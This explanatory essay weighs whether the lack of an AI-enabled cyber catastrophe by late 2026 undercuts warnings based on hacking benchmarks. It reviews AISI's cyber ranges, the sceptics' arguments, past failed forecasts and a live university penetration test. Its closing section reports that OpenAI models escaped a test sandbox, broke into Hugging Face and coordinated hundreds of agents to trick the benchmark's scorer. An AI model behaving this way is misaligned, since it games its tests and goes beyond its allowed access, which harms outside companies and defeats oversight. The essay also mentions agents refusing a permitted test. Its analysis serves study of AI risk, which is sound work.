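# Does the Absence of a Major AI-Enabled Cyber Catastrophe Undercut Benchmark-Based Warnings?

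## What the warnings claim and what would count as a catastrophe

An AI-enabled cyberattack is a break-in, theft or act of sabotage against computer systems in which an AI model does some or all of the attacker's work. Since 2024, language models have improved very fast on tests of hacking skill, and AI companies and government agencies have cited the results when warning of serious harm. As of early December 2026, no AI-enabled attack has done damage on the scale of the worst cyberattacks on record, and some people conclude that the tests overstate the danger. Epoch AI, a research institute, described an early version of this argument in June 2026. On a range of tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose release Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, but no catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5.

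### How the tests work

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw to break in. A flaw without an exploit is often harmless, because it may sit in code that no outsider can reach, or another layer of protection may block any attempt to use it. A "zero-day" is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed.

The simplest tests of hacking skill are capture-the-flag tasks, or CTFs, in which the player must find a string of characters, the flag, hidden inside a program, an encrypted file or a small website. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on 40 tasks from professional CTF competitions. The headline figure on its leaderboard is the share of tasks that a model solves unguided, meaning without having the task broken into smaller steps.

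That figure rose from about 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with most of the rise in the second half of 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous skills. Published solutions to public puzzles can end up in a model's training data, so its score may partly reflect memorized answers. Irregular therefore also keeps a private set. On its hardest private puzzles, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the whole jump. Irregular attributes some of the improvement to better software around the models.

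Even a hard puzzle tests one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to move from one machine to the next, often for days, and recover when something fails. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, built cyber ranges to test whether models can do this. These are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish.

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a small company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attacker's goal as stealing data from a protected internal database. To do this, the model has to map the network, exploit a machine, steal login details, use them to reach other machines and reverse-engineer unfamiliar programs. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step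 Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds that each tenfold increase in the computing power spent on an attempt improves performance by roughly the same amount, with no observed plateau. A failed attempt may therefore be due to limited computing power as much as to a weak model.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a month later a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment that no model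 had completed before, in 3 of 10.

AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access to them. It said it did not know whether the model could attack well-defended networks, because The Last Ones had no active defenders and little defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

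Models were still improving quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks they could complete on their own was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, imitates the defended network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review the architecture. The network has separate corporate, management and research divisions, each with its own system for controlling who may log in to what. Internal traffic is signed or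 encrypted, administrators work from a dedicated machine, and automated security software runs on the computers.

AISI deliberately left a route for the attacker to find in The Last Ones, but not in Zero Energy, where the model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers. To succeed, it had to recover the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password, which an attacker can use much like the password itself.

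AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) covers three OpenAI models. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
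| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in the headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The way the two Astra models got in surprised AISI more than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its earlier ranges.

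Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and other controls meant to prevent misuse. No security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the intrusion. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, also lists smaller concessions. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

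A misconfigured router also let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI treats the runs as starting from assumed compromise, as though an intruder already had a foothold. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence of what a model can do once it has some internal access, but much weaker evidence of whether it can get in from outside.

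Other features of the test could have led it to understate what the models can do. The models had no internet access, and a larger budget, better supporting software or a human steering the attack could each have improved the results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". The network's small size could have made the attack harder, because there were fewer ways in, but also easier, because there was less to get lost in.

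A second evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was more cautious. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, and that its use in attacks "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, though "hardened" has no fixed meaning in this field.

### Who warned, and in what words

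A benchmark-based warning is a claim that AI will cause serious cyber harm, based mainly on model scores in tests like these. The best-known warnings differ considerably in what they predict, and some also draw on other evidence.

OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its future models would probably pose a high cyber risk. Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* paraphrased this as meaning that a model would significantly lower the skill and time a person needs for certain kinds of attack. In testimony to Congress that Axios published the following week, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that probes the company's own models, predicted "an unprecedented scale of cyberattacks". Graham had evidence beyond test scores, since Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier that Chinese government hackers had tricked its model Claude into breaking into organisations for them.

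Anthropic issued its own warning in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, the company considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to "secure the world's most critical software".

In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months", the agencies said (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). They did not say what this transformation would look like, and in September Martin (2026) still called its nature unclear in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. This vagueness makes the June warning equally hard to confirm or refute.

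The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was more specific on 3 November 2026, when he spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". He reasoned that AI lets people find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities at a new scale. The supporting evidence was that software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update.

NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a more purely benchmark-based warning, followed on 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results. In it, the agency told all organisations that progress in frontier models had changed their risk calculus. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency's description of the test result, "a significant step up in cyber capability", and its advice to expose fewer systems to the internet.

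### NotPetya as the yardstick

None of those phrases quantifies the harm. The usual reference point for a very large cyberattack is NotPetya, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military.

On 27 June 2017 the attackers sent out malware through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular in Ukraine. It scrambled infected computers' disks and displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not recover the data because the attackers' aim was to destroy it. The malware then spread on its own using EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked that spring. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to neighbouring ones, including those with Microsoft's fix for EternalBlue. Within hours it had spread from Ukraine to multinational companies, including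 the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

A cyber catastrophe here means a single attack or linked wave of attacks with damage on the scale of NotPetya or worse. Attacks count as linked if they belong to one campaign or exploit the same flaw. The threshold is a convention, and because it measures damage in money, it would miss an attack on hospitals that killed people but cost far less than $10 billion.

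An incident surge is a clear rise in the number of attacks above the earlier trend, whether or not any one of them is catastrophic. Either can happen without the other. Suppose criminals carried out 10,000 extra extortion attacks in a year, unconnected with one another, at an average cost of $200,000. The attacks would cost $2 billion in total and the surge would be clear in any decent statistics, but none would be a catastrophe. NotPetya was a catastrophe, but as a single operation it would barely change a yearly count of attacks.

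NotPetya also illustrates that damage depends only loosely on the skill that hacking tests measure. Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw three months earlier, and the attackers got in through a small software company's update server. The damage grew so large because the malware spread by itself, thousands of firms ran the same accounting program, and the attackers were willing to destroy indiscriminately. A run of Zero Energy ends when the model has recovered one password, so it does not measure what an attacker would do next or how far the attack would spread.

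### Four claims in one warning

A sentence such as "AI now poses a severe cyber threat" can contain any of four claims, or all of them at once:

1. **Capability.** A model can do a certain thing, such as take over a defended network, when someone sets it to the task under test conditions.
2. **Uplift.** Attackers achieve more with the model than they would without it.
3. **Surge.** The number of attacks will rise above its earlier trend.
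4. **Catastrophe.** An attack or linked wave of attacks will do damage on the scale of NotPetya.

Each step down the list requires further conditions. A model's capability gives attackers uplift only if they can get hold of the model, get past its safeguards, and do better with it than with the tools they already have. Uplift produces a surge if attackers use the saved effort to launch more attacks and defenders do not improve at the same rate. A surge can go on for years without a catastrophe if the extra attacks are small and unconnected.

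Most of the published warnings fall in the upper part of the list. OpenAI defines "Critical", its top risk level for hacking, purely by capability. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI has put GPT-6.2 Astra at that level, and AISI considers that Zero Energy supports the rating. OpenAI's December 2025 warning about skill and time was a claim of uplift. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) also claims uplift, judging that AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors while leaving their goals largely unchanged. Graham and Horne predicted a surge. Anthropic's reference to the world's most critical software comes nearest to a claim of catastrophe,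 but it describes what the company wanted to protect and doesn't forecast a particular loss.

The absence of a catastrophe is direct evidence against only the catastrophe claim, and only if the person making it gave a date that has passed or a probability high enough to make the absence surprising. It can indirectly lower confidence in the other three claims, to the extent that a catastrophe should already have followed if they were true. Better evidence is available for most of them. For example, anyone who doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over Zero Energy could ask for another dozen runs, which would cost about $2,000 at the median price.

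Uplift is harder to measure. AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker, as Zorz notes. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with humans in offensive operations and reached the conclusion in their title. But they also think that relevant assessments will now probably need live defenders who can detect and counter an attack. The surge claim has to be tested against counts of incidents.

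## The case that the missing catastrophe shows benchmarks overstate the danger

Set out in steps, the sceptical inference runs as follows:

1. If scores in hacking tests tracked danger, harm from cyberattacks would have risen along with the scores.
2. The scores rose steeply.
3. Harm did not rise.
4. So the scores do not track danger.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The second premise is hard to dispute. The third depends on the date and on what counts as harm. If harm means a cyber catastrophe, the premise still holds in early December 2026. If it means a surge in incidents, the premise looked true until the autumn. On 22 September the reporter Alexander Martin wrote that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June but that no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared. By 1 December, security firms in a Reuters survey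 of 16 were reporting that breaches had risen by 30% to 100%, and they blamed AI (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*).

The sceptic has to choose one sense of "harm" for both the first and third premises, but each premise is most secure for a different kind of harm. The first is most plausible for ordinary attacks, which happen all the time and should respond fairly smoothly to a better tool. The third is safest for catastrophes, which are so rare that several years could pass without one even if the danger had grown. Since the autumn, neither sense has supported the argument as well as it did before.

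### Why better exploits need not bring more attacks

Most sceptics focus on the link between capability and harm. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, an essay from spring 2026, Joshua Saxe argues against the view that exponential growth in AI's ability to find vulnerabilities leads to exponential growth in attacks. He found this view of attackers in most commentary on Claude Mythos Preview.

Saxe argues that if attackers behaved like that, some earlier forecasts should already have come true. Chatbots that pass for human should have set off a flood of social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or passwords), convincing AI voices a flood of phone fraud, and deepfakes a flood of misinformation. Saxe saw some of each, but far less than the more dramatic forecasts had predicted, even though the tools were almost free and took no special skill to use. He expects new exploits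 to spread even more slowly, because using one against a real target takes more skill and infrastructure than adding AI to a phishing business.

Saxe argues that attackers start from an outcome they want and look for the easiest way to get it. Most can already manage with phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched flaws, so a shortage of new vulnerabilities doesn't hold them back. He allows that attackers may be adopting AI along a slowly rising exponential. He wants analysts to ask which groups a model like Mythos would unblock, and how much more they would then accomplish.

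A reader objected in a comment on the essay that the flood had in fact come. Losses that victims reported to the FBI's internet crime centre rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, or about 38% a year. These totals don't separate AI-assisted fraud from the rest, so they can't show how much of the rise was due to AI. But reported losses had already reached about $10 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Losses therefore grew at a faster percentage rate before ChatGPT's release than after it, which fits Saxe's view better than the reader's, though they still doubled in the three years after the release.

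Saxe's argument is compatible with the tests being accurate, although it is sometimes taken as a reason to distrust them. In each of his examples the technology worked. Chatbots do write fluent messages, and the absence of a flood of fraud was no evidence that they don't. By the same reasoning, a quiet few months after the Mythos announcement would be weak evidence of how well Mythos finds flaws. Of the four claims that a warning can contain, Saxe grants capability, treats uplift as an open question and denies that a surge follows automatically. If he is right, capability can climb for years while harm stays flat, so the first premise of the sceptical argument fails whenever "danger" means what a model can do. Sceptics can still draw the narrower conclusion that people who forecast attacks from test scores are forecasting badly.

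Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, goes further and doubts the capability too. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), from early September, he agrees with Saxe that attackers take the path of least resistance. He also points to AISI's April result, in which Mythos Preview failed in 7 of 10 attempts on an undefended network. Hutchins put the cost at $2,500 to $12,500 per attempt, which works out to roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success, enough to hire several human operators.

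That argument was good in April but weaker by September. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, and the Zero Energy results then undercut most of what remained of the argument. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a better-protected network in every completed run at a median cost of $168, about a fiftieth of Hutchins's lowest figure. The network still had no live defenders, so his complaint about that still holds.

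### States that already have the access they want

In *The Myths of Mythos* (June or early July 2026), James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, applies an argument similar to Saxe's to governments rather than to attackers in general. He thinks the leading cyber powers, including Russia, China, the United States, Britain and Israel, have probably had Mythos-like abilities for years, at a higher price. America's main opponents employ thousands of hackers who already succeed at most of what they try. China, for instance, has broken into tens of millions of household devices as well as research institutions and critical infrastructure. Because these opponents already have so much access, a cheaper way to break in adds little.

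According to Lewis, an implicit political limit keeps these states from launching destructive attacks in peacetime. They want to avoid anything that could escalate into a larger conflict, and a better AI model doesn't change that.

Lewis did expect an immediate surge in cybercrime, because more people would be able to find flaws and use them faster than defenders could repair them. He thought countries and gangs that had lacked the resources to exploit vulnerabilities at all would gain the most, and he worried most about banks, which have better protection than most organizations. Lewis dismisses talk of existential risk, but he made one of the central predictions of the benchmark-based warnings some months before the security firms reported the rise in breaches.

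He also argued that a state that finds new vulnerabilities with AI would probably begin by hiding malicious code in its opponents' systems for later use. This weakens the sceptical inference, because the hidden code would not show up in the damage figures, and we would expect those figures to stay low even as the danger grew.

### The practitioners' doubts in spring 2026

Network defenders had more practical objections. In May 2026, a month after Mythos was announced, Reuters reported that the early fears about it were looking overstated. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos a real technical advance but thought the response went well beyond what anyone knew about how the model would perform in the field. A vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than they could handle "for months if not years",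 and that the hard part was checking the bugs, ranking them and fixing them without breaking anything.

The same researcher conceded that Mythos found more flaws from vaguer instructions than earlier models had, which lowers the barrier to entry. The bottleneck they described mainly affects defenders, because a company has to deal with every serious flaw in its software, while an attacker needs only one that works. Anthony Grieco of Cisco saw a different obstacle, that users needed a lot of computing power and well-built software around the model to get the most out of it. Nick Adam of the financial firm State Street expected that barrier to fall quickly.

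Other writers that spring accepted that AI was changing attacks but objected to the emphasis on spectacular ones. Jiwon Lim, in CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, called the fears about autonomous attacks "understandable, but misplaced". The security company CrowdStrike had counted 89% more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but Lim noted that most of these used existing techniques, only faster and more cheaply. She saw a significant gap between what a model could do in a laboratory and what attackers had deployed, partly because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected companies. *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, from the consultancy TrustedSec, made a similar complaint. It considered stolen passwords, phishing and old flaws the bigger problem for most organisations, and Mythos an addition to them. That is sound advice about priorities,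 but an additional threat still increases the danger.

The most developed sceptical theory is in Maschmeyer's *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (2026), which appeared on 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Maschmeyer, a political scientist, distinguishes efficiency from effectiveness. AI lets attackers do more with less, but he sees little evidence that it helps them achieve what they couldn't before. He argues that language models are good at detection, which defenders need, but poor at deception, which attackers need. He therefore expects AI to help weak attackers against poorly protected victims, but to do little for skilled attackers against well-protected ones, or even make them less effective by adding errors.

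He tests this against three cases. In June 2025 Xbow, an AI model from a startup of the same name, reached the top of the leaderboard on HackerOne, a website that ranks hackers by the flaws they report. It had submitted close to 1,000 flaws, but a security researcher who examined its profile considered many of them fairly basic. In the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work against about 30 targets, but the attackers got into only a few. In early 2026 a few hackers used more than 1,000 prompts to Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. A month earlier, a group using traditional methods had stolen more than 15 times as much data.

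These cases suggest that AI wasn't yet beating the best human hackers. They are less convincing as evidence for Maschmeyer's view that language models have an inherent, and therefore lasting, weakness in original and deceptive work. In Zero Energy, the two Astra models devised experiments on unfamiliar services and built their own tools, which looks much like original work. Whether they could have deceived anyone is unknown, because no one was watching. Maschmeyer also mentions that improved defences could explain the lack of major AI-powered attacks, in which case that lack would not be evidence that the models are weak.

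### Thirty years of forecasts

Warnings of cyber catastrophe have a long history of failing. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recalls in *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* (2025) that *The Economist* illustrated a 2010 cover on cyber war with a city skyline under a 9/11-style attack, and that Leon Panetta, as US defence secretary, warned of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". Martin observes that cyberspace has seen plenty of harm but none of the global catastrophes that people predicted. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) makes the same complaint and traces such language to the United States in the early 1990s.

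Some people who gave the warnings may not have believed them. Lewis's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (CSIS, 2020) describes an early report's author who had warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor when it was clear that none was coming. When asked why, he said he had hoped to scare people into action.

In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) connects this history to AI. Axios reported in October that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. Lawson, who studies the language of cyber threats, traces the exercise to a series of war games at the research organisation RAND. In one war game scenario, published in 1996, Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States was at war with Iran, and as of mid-October Lawson judged cyberattacks the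 least effective of Iran's responses.

Earlier wars had gone much the same way. In *The Cyber Wars That Weren't* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), US Air Force officer Derek Ray compared Russia's war in Ukraine, the war between Israel and Hamas, and the June 2025 fighting between Israel and Iran. He found that cyberattacks caused nothing beyond tactical disruption in any of them. Russia stepped up its cyberattacks a month before the 2022 invasion and again in the final 24 hours, and it targeted the electricity grid and water supply, but bombs, drones and missiles did far more damage. Ray thinks the early Russian attacks may have backfired by warning Ukraine of the invasion.

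Wars are an unusual test, though, because an army that can hit a power station with a missile has little need to hack it. The wartime record mostly shows that explosives work better than hacking. A criminal gang, or a government that wants to do damage without going to war, can't use missiles instead.

John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI made a more numerical version of the historical argument in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, from autumn 2025. NotPetya, possibly the costliest cyberattack ever, cost $10 billion, and very large attacks more often cost hundreds of millions. AI would have to multiply such damage many times over to change the world.

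Critics object that the latest warnings don't explain how a catastrophe would happen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of taking over the entire internet. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reported on 17 September that Ciaran Martin did not consider the warning credible. Amodei hadn't explained how the agents would break in, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape the police. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne complained to Johnson of "magical thinking" that jumps from AI hacking everything to AI controlling everything. The criticism is fair, but it is too early to count Amodei's forecast among the failed ones, because its deadline falls somewhere between the spring and autumn of 2027.

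### How the sceptics' arguments have aged

All these writers published before AISI released the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026 and before the Reuters survey of security firms.

| Text | Written | What it doubts | Later evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Autumn 2025 | That AI can break into the best-protected systems | Mythos Preview and Zero Energy |
| Maschmeyer | 8 April 2026 | That AI makes skilled attackers more effective | Zero Energy |
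| Saxe | April–June 2026 | That better exploits bring a flood of attacks | The autumn rise in breaches |
| TechCentral | May 2026 | That Mythos-level models put new kinds of hacking within immediate reach | The autumn rise in breaches |
| CEPA | June–July 2026 | That AI creates an existential cyber threat | The autumn rise, which Lewis had expected |
| MalwareTech | Early September 2026 | That the models are good enough and that attackers are adopting them | Both the rise and Zero Energy |
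| Lawson | 14 October 2026 | That catastrophe is inevitable | None so far |

Doubts about capability have held up worst. In the autumn of 2025, the security technologist Bruce Schneier told Transformer that he wasn't worried. He asked whether anyone could tell an AI to break into a network and have it succeed, and answered that the early results weren't great. By July 2026, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier, 2026), he considered most current AI systems, not only the best ones, able to carry out cyberattacks automatically. About a year after his Transformer comments, AISI gave the Astra models very nearly the instruction he had described, and they succeeded.

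Saxe's position is harder to score because he denied that attacks would explode, and it isn't obvious that a rise of 30% to 100% is an explosion. Sceptics can also reasonably ask how much of the rise is due to AI. In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, written on 23 October, Lawson (2026) examines a widely shared list of alarming incidents, including a hack of refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. The list's author suggested that AI agents might have been involved, but experts had told Politico that the hackers most likely used traditional methods on devices that were needlessly exposed to the internet. Lawson is right about that case, but one bad example isn't enough to dismiss an increase that many firms noticed at once.

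### Whether human failures are a fair guide to AI

The failed forecasts are evidence about AI only to the extent that whatever prevented a catastrophe in the past still prevents one now. How wrong they look also depends on the definition of catastrophe. When Lewis wrote in 2020 that there had never been a catastrophic cyberattack, he required mass effects that included casualties and destruction, so NotPetya didn't qualify. If damage on NotPetya's scale is enough, there has been at least one catastrophe since the mid-1990s, and the forecasts look somewhat less wrong.

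Lewis's 2020 article gave reasons for the absence of a catastrophe, and we can ask which of them AI affects. His first reason was that most states and all non-state groups lacked the ability to carry out a catastrophic attack, which requires reconnaissance, purpose-built tools and often simultaneous strikes on many targets. AI models are starting to supply that ability. Maschmeyer doubts that AI will transform conflict between states, but agrees that operational and organisational constraints kept the old predictions from coming true and that AI could overcome them.

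Schneier's 2026 essay recalls a failed warning from 1998, when seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier calls this partly real and partly bravado, but hacking at that level did take skill. Ready-made tools later let unskilled people attack too, and AI is reducing the need for skill much further. If catastrophes failed to happen mainly because few people had the skill to cause one, their absence over the past thirty years is a poor guide to the next few years.

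Lewis's other reasons have more to do with motive. Potential attackers feared that the United States would identify them and retaliate. AI may weaken this deterrent a little because, as Lim points out, machine-written code and messages lack the personal habits that investigators use to recognise an author. States preferred espionage and coercion to starting a war, and criminals had little to earn from mass destruction. These motives don't depend on how hard hacking is. Lewis also argued that modern economies repair damage quickly, which they would do whether or not the attacker used AI.

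But political limits on state cyberattacks have failed before, if the Russian military was indeed behind NotPetya. Whether or not the attackers meant it to spread beyond Ukraine, a state can exceed the limits it sets itself by releasing malware that spreads further than planned.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, raised the more basic objection in Transformer that nobody has used systems like these before, so there is no database from which to work out the risk, and people may feel safer than they are. Her objection has some force, but it would rule out confident warnings as well as confident reassurance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives a more specific reason to expect a break with the past. Hacking is entirely digital, so developers can train a model on the activity it will later perform and get results quickly. The same review collected nine arguments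 from the literature that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, which suggests there was little agreement even before AI.

The old record is therefore strongest as evidence about governments and about criminals who want money, because lack of skill was never the main thing keeping them from mass destruction. It is much weaker evidence about people who wanted to cause a catastrophe but didn't know how. Nobody knows how many of them there are, because until recently they couldn't carry out the attacks that would have put them in the record.

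## The case that the warnings stand, and the case that benchmarks never measured risk

Two groups of writers reject the sceptics' conclusion, for reasons that don't fit together well. One group thinks benchmark scores track real ability, so something other than weak models must explain the absence of a catastrophe. The other thinks a test score could never have measured the danger, so a year without a catastrophe can't show that it measured the danger wrongly.

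Anyone arguing that the warnings stand needs evidence from outside the test ranges, because AISI built those ranges itself and nobody was using or defending them. Two good examples are a 2025 trial on a working university network and an unplanned break-in at a company in July 2026.

### The trial on a live university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents and human professionals on the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks held about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, five of them accessible only through the university's VPN. The professionals were ten penetration testers, people who attack a client's systems with permission and report the flaws. The researchers paid them $2,000 each and asked for at least 10 hours' work.

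Six existing AI agents took part, along with ARTEMIS, which the researchers built for the trial. ARTEMIS is a scaffold, software that lets a model run tools, keep notes and divide up a job. One model supervises, others investigate several machines at once, and a final module checks whether each reported flaw is real.

Every valid flaw earned points for severity, from 1 (minor) to 8 (critical), and for technical complexity, meaning how hard it was to detect and to exploit. A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it earned no exploitation points and lost a fifth of their value. The main entrants' results were as follows.

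| Entrant | Flaws reported | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best human | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring human | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

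The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten humans. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would also have come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone. The other three agents found nothing. Two refused the task and one stalled while still mapping the network.

In the trial by Lin and colleagues, an AI as good as a strong human tester cost about as much as one. The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Lin and colleagues stress the low price of AI by citing $18 an hour for ARTEMIS, but that version ran on GPT-5 and beat only five of the ten humans. The stronger version's advantage was that it could work on several targets at once without getting tired.

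ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten humans found, because it couldn't properly operate the graphical interface in front of it. But ARTEMIS works through text commands, so it got into an older server that the humans gave up on when their browsers refused to load the page. When the researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that humans had found and it had missed, it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it had more trouble recognising where a flaw might be than exploiting one.

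The trial was easier than a real attack in one important way, because the university's IT staff knew about it and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The sample was also too small for statistical tests, and 10 hours is much shorter than the one or two weeks of a normal engagement. So the trial is good evidence that AI could find and use flaws in a real network, but it doesn't show whether the agents would have got past staff who were trying to stop them.

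Lin and colleagues also ran GPT-5 on Cybench, the set of 40 puzzles. The model solved 45.9% of them with CyAgent as its scaffold and 48.6% with ARTEMIS, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the live network, it scored 19.4 with CyAgent and 53.2 with ARTEMIS, a large difference in practical ability that the puzzle scores did not reflect.

GPT-5's Cybench score with an ordinary scaffold understated what the model could do with a better one, whereas sceptics usually worry that benchmarks overstate ability. Lin and colleagues noticed a similar mismatch across several hacking benchmarks, where leading models still scored around 50% or less although attackers were already using those models successfully.

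### The break-in at Hugging Face

Axios reported the Stanford result in December 2025 and added that fully autonomous attacks "remain out of reach", a judgement that held for seven months. It reasoned that attackers still needed special tools, human operators or tricks to get past a model's refusals.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models must write working exploits for 898 known flaws in real software. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release, escaped from a test environment with no direct internet access and then got into Hugging Face's live systems. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) counts at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities that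 the models used across the two companies.

OpenAI first said that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the benchmark's answers. Two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, later studied the agents' records at OpenAI's request and reached a different conclusion (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce an answer to any task without solving it properly, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get the automatic scorer to accept those answers.

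METR and Redwood identified 1,200 agents, each a separate running copy of a model, that had exchanged 70,000 messages through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible, and the agents' discussions were overwhelmingly about the hardest tasks. OpenAI reported that the worst behaviour came when it gave agents a great deal of computing power and a task they might not be able to solve.

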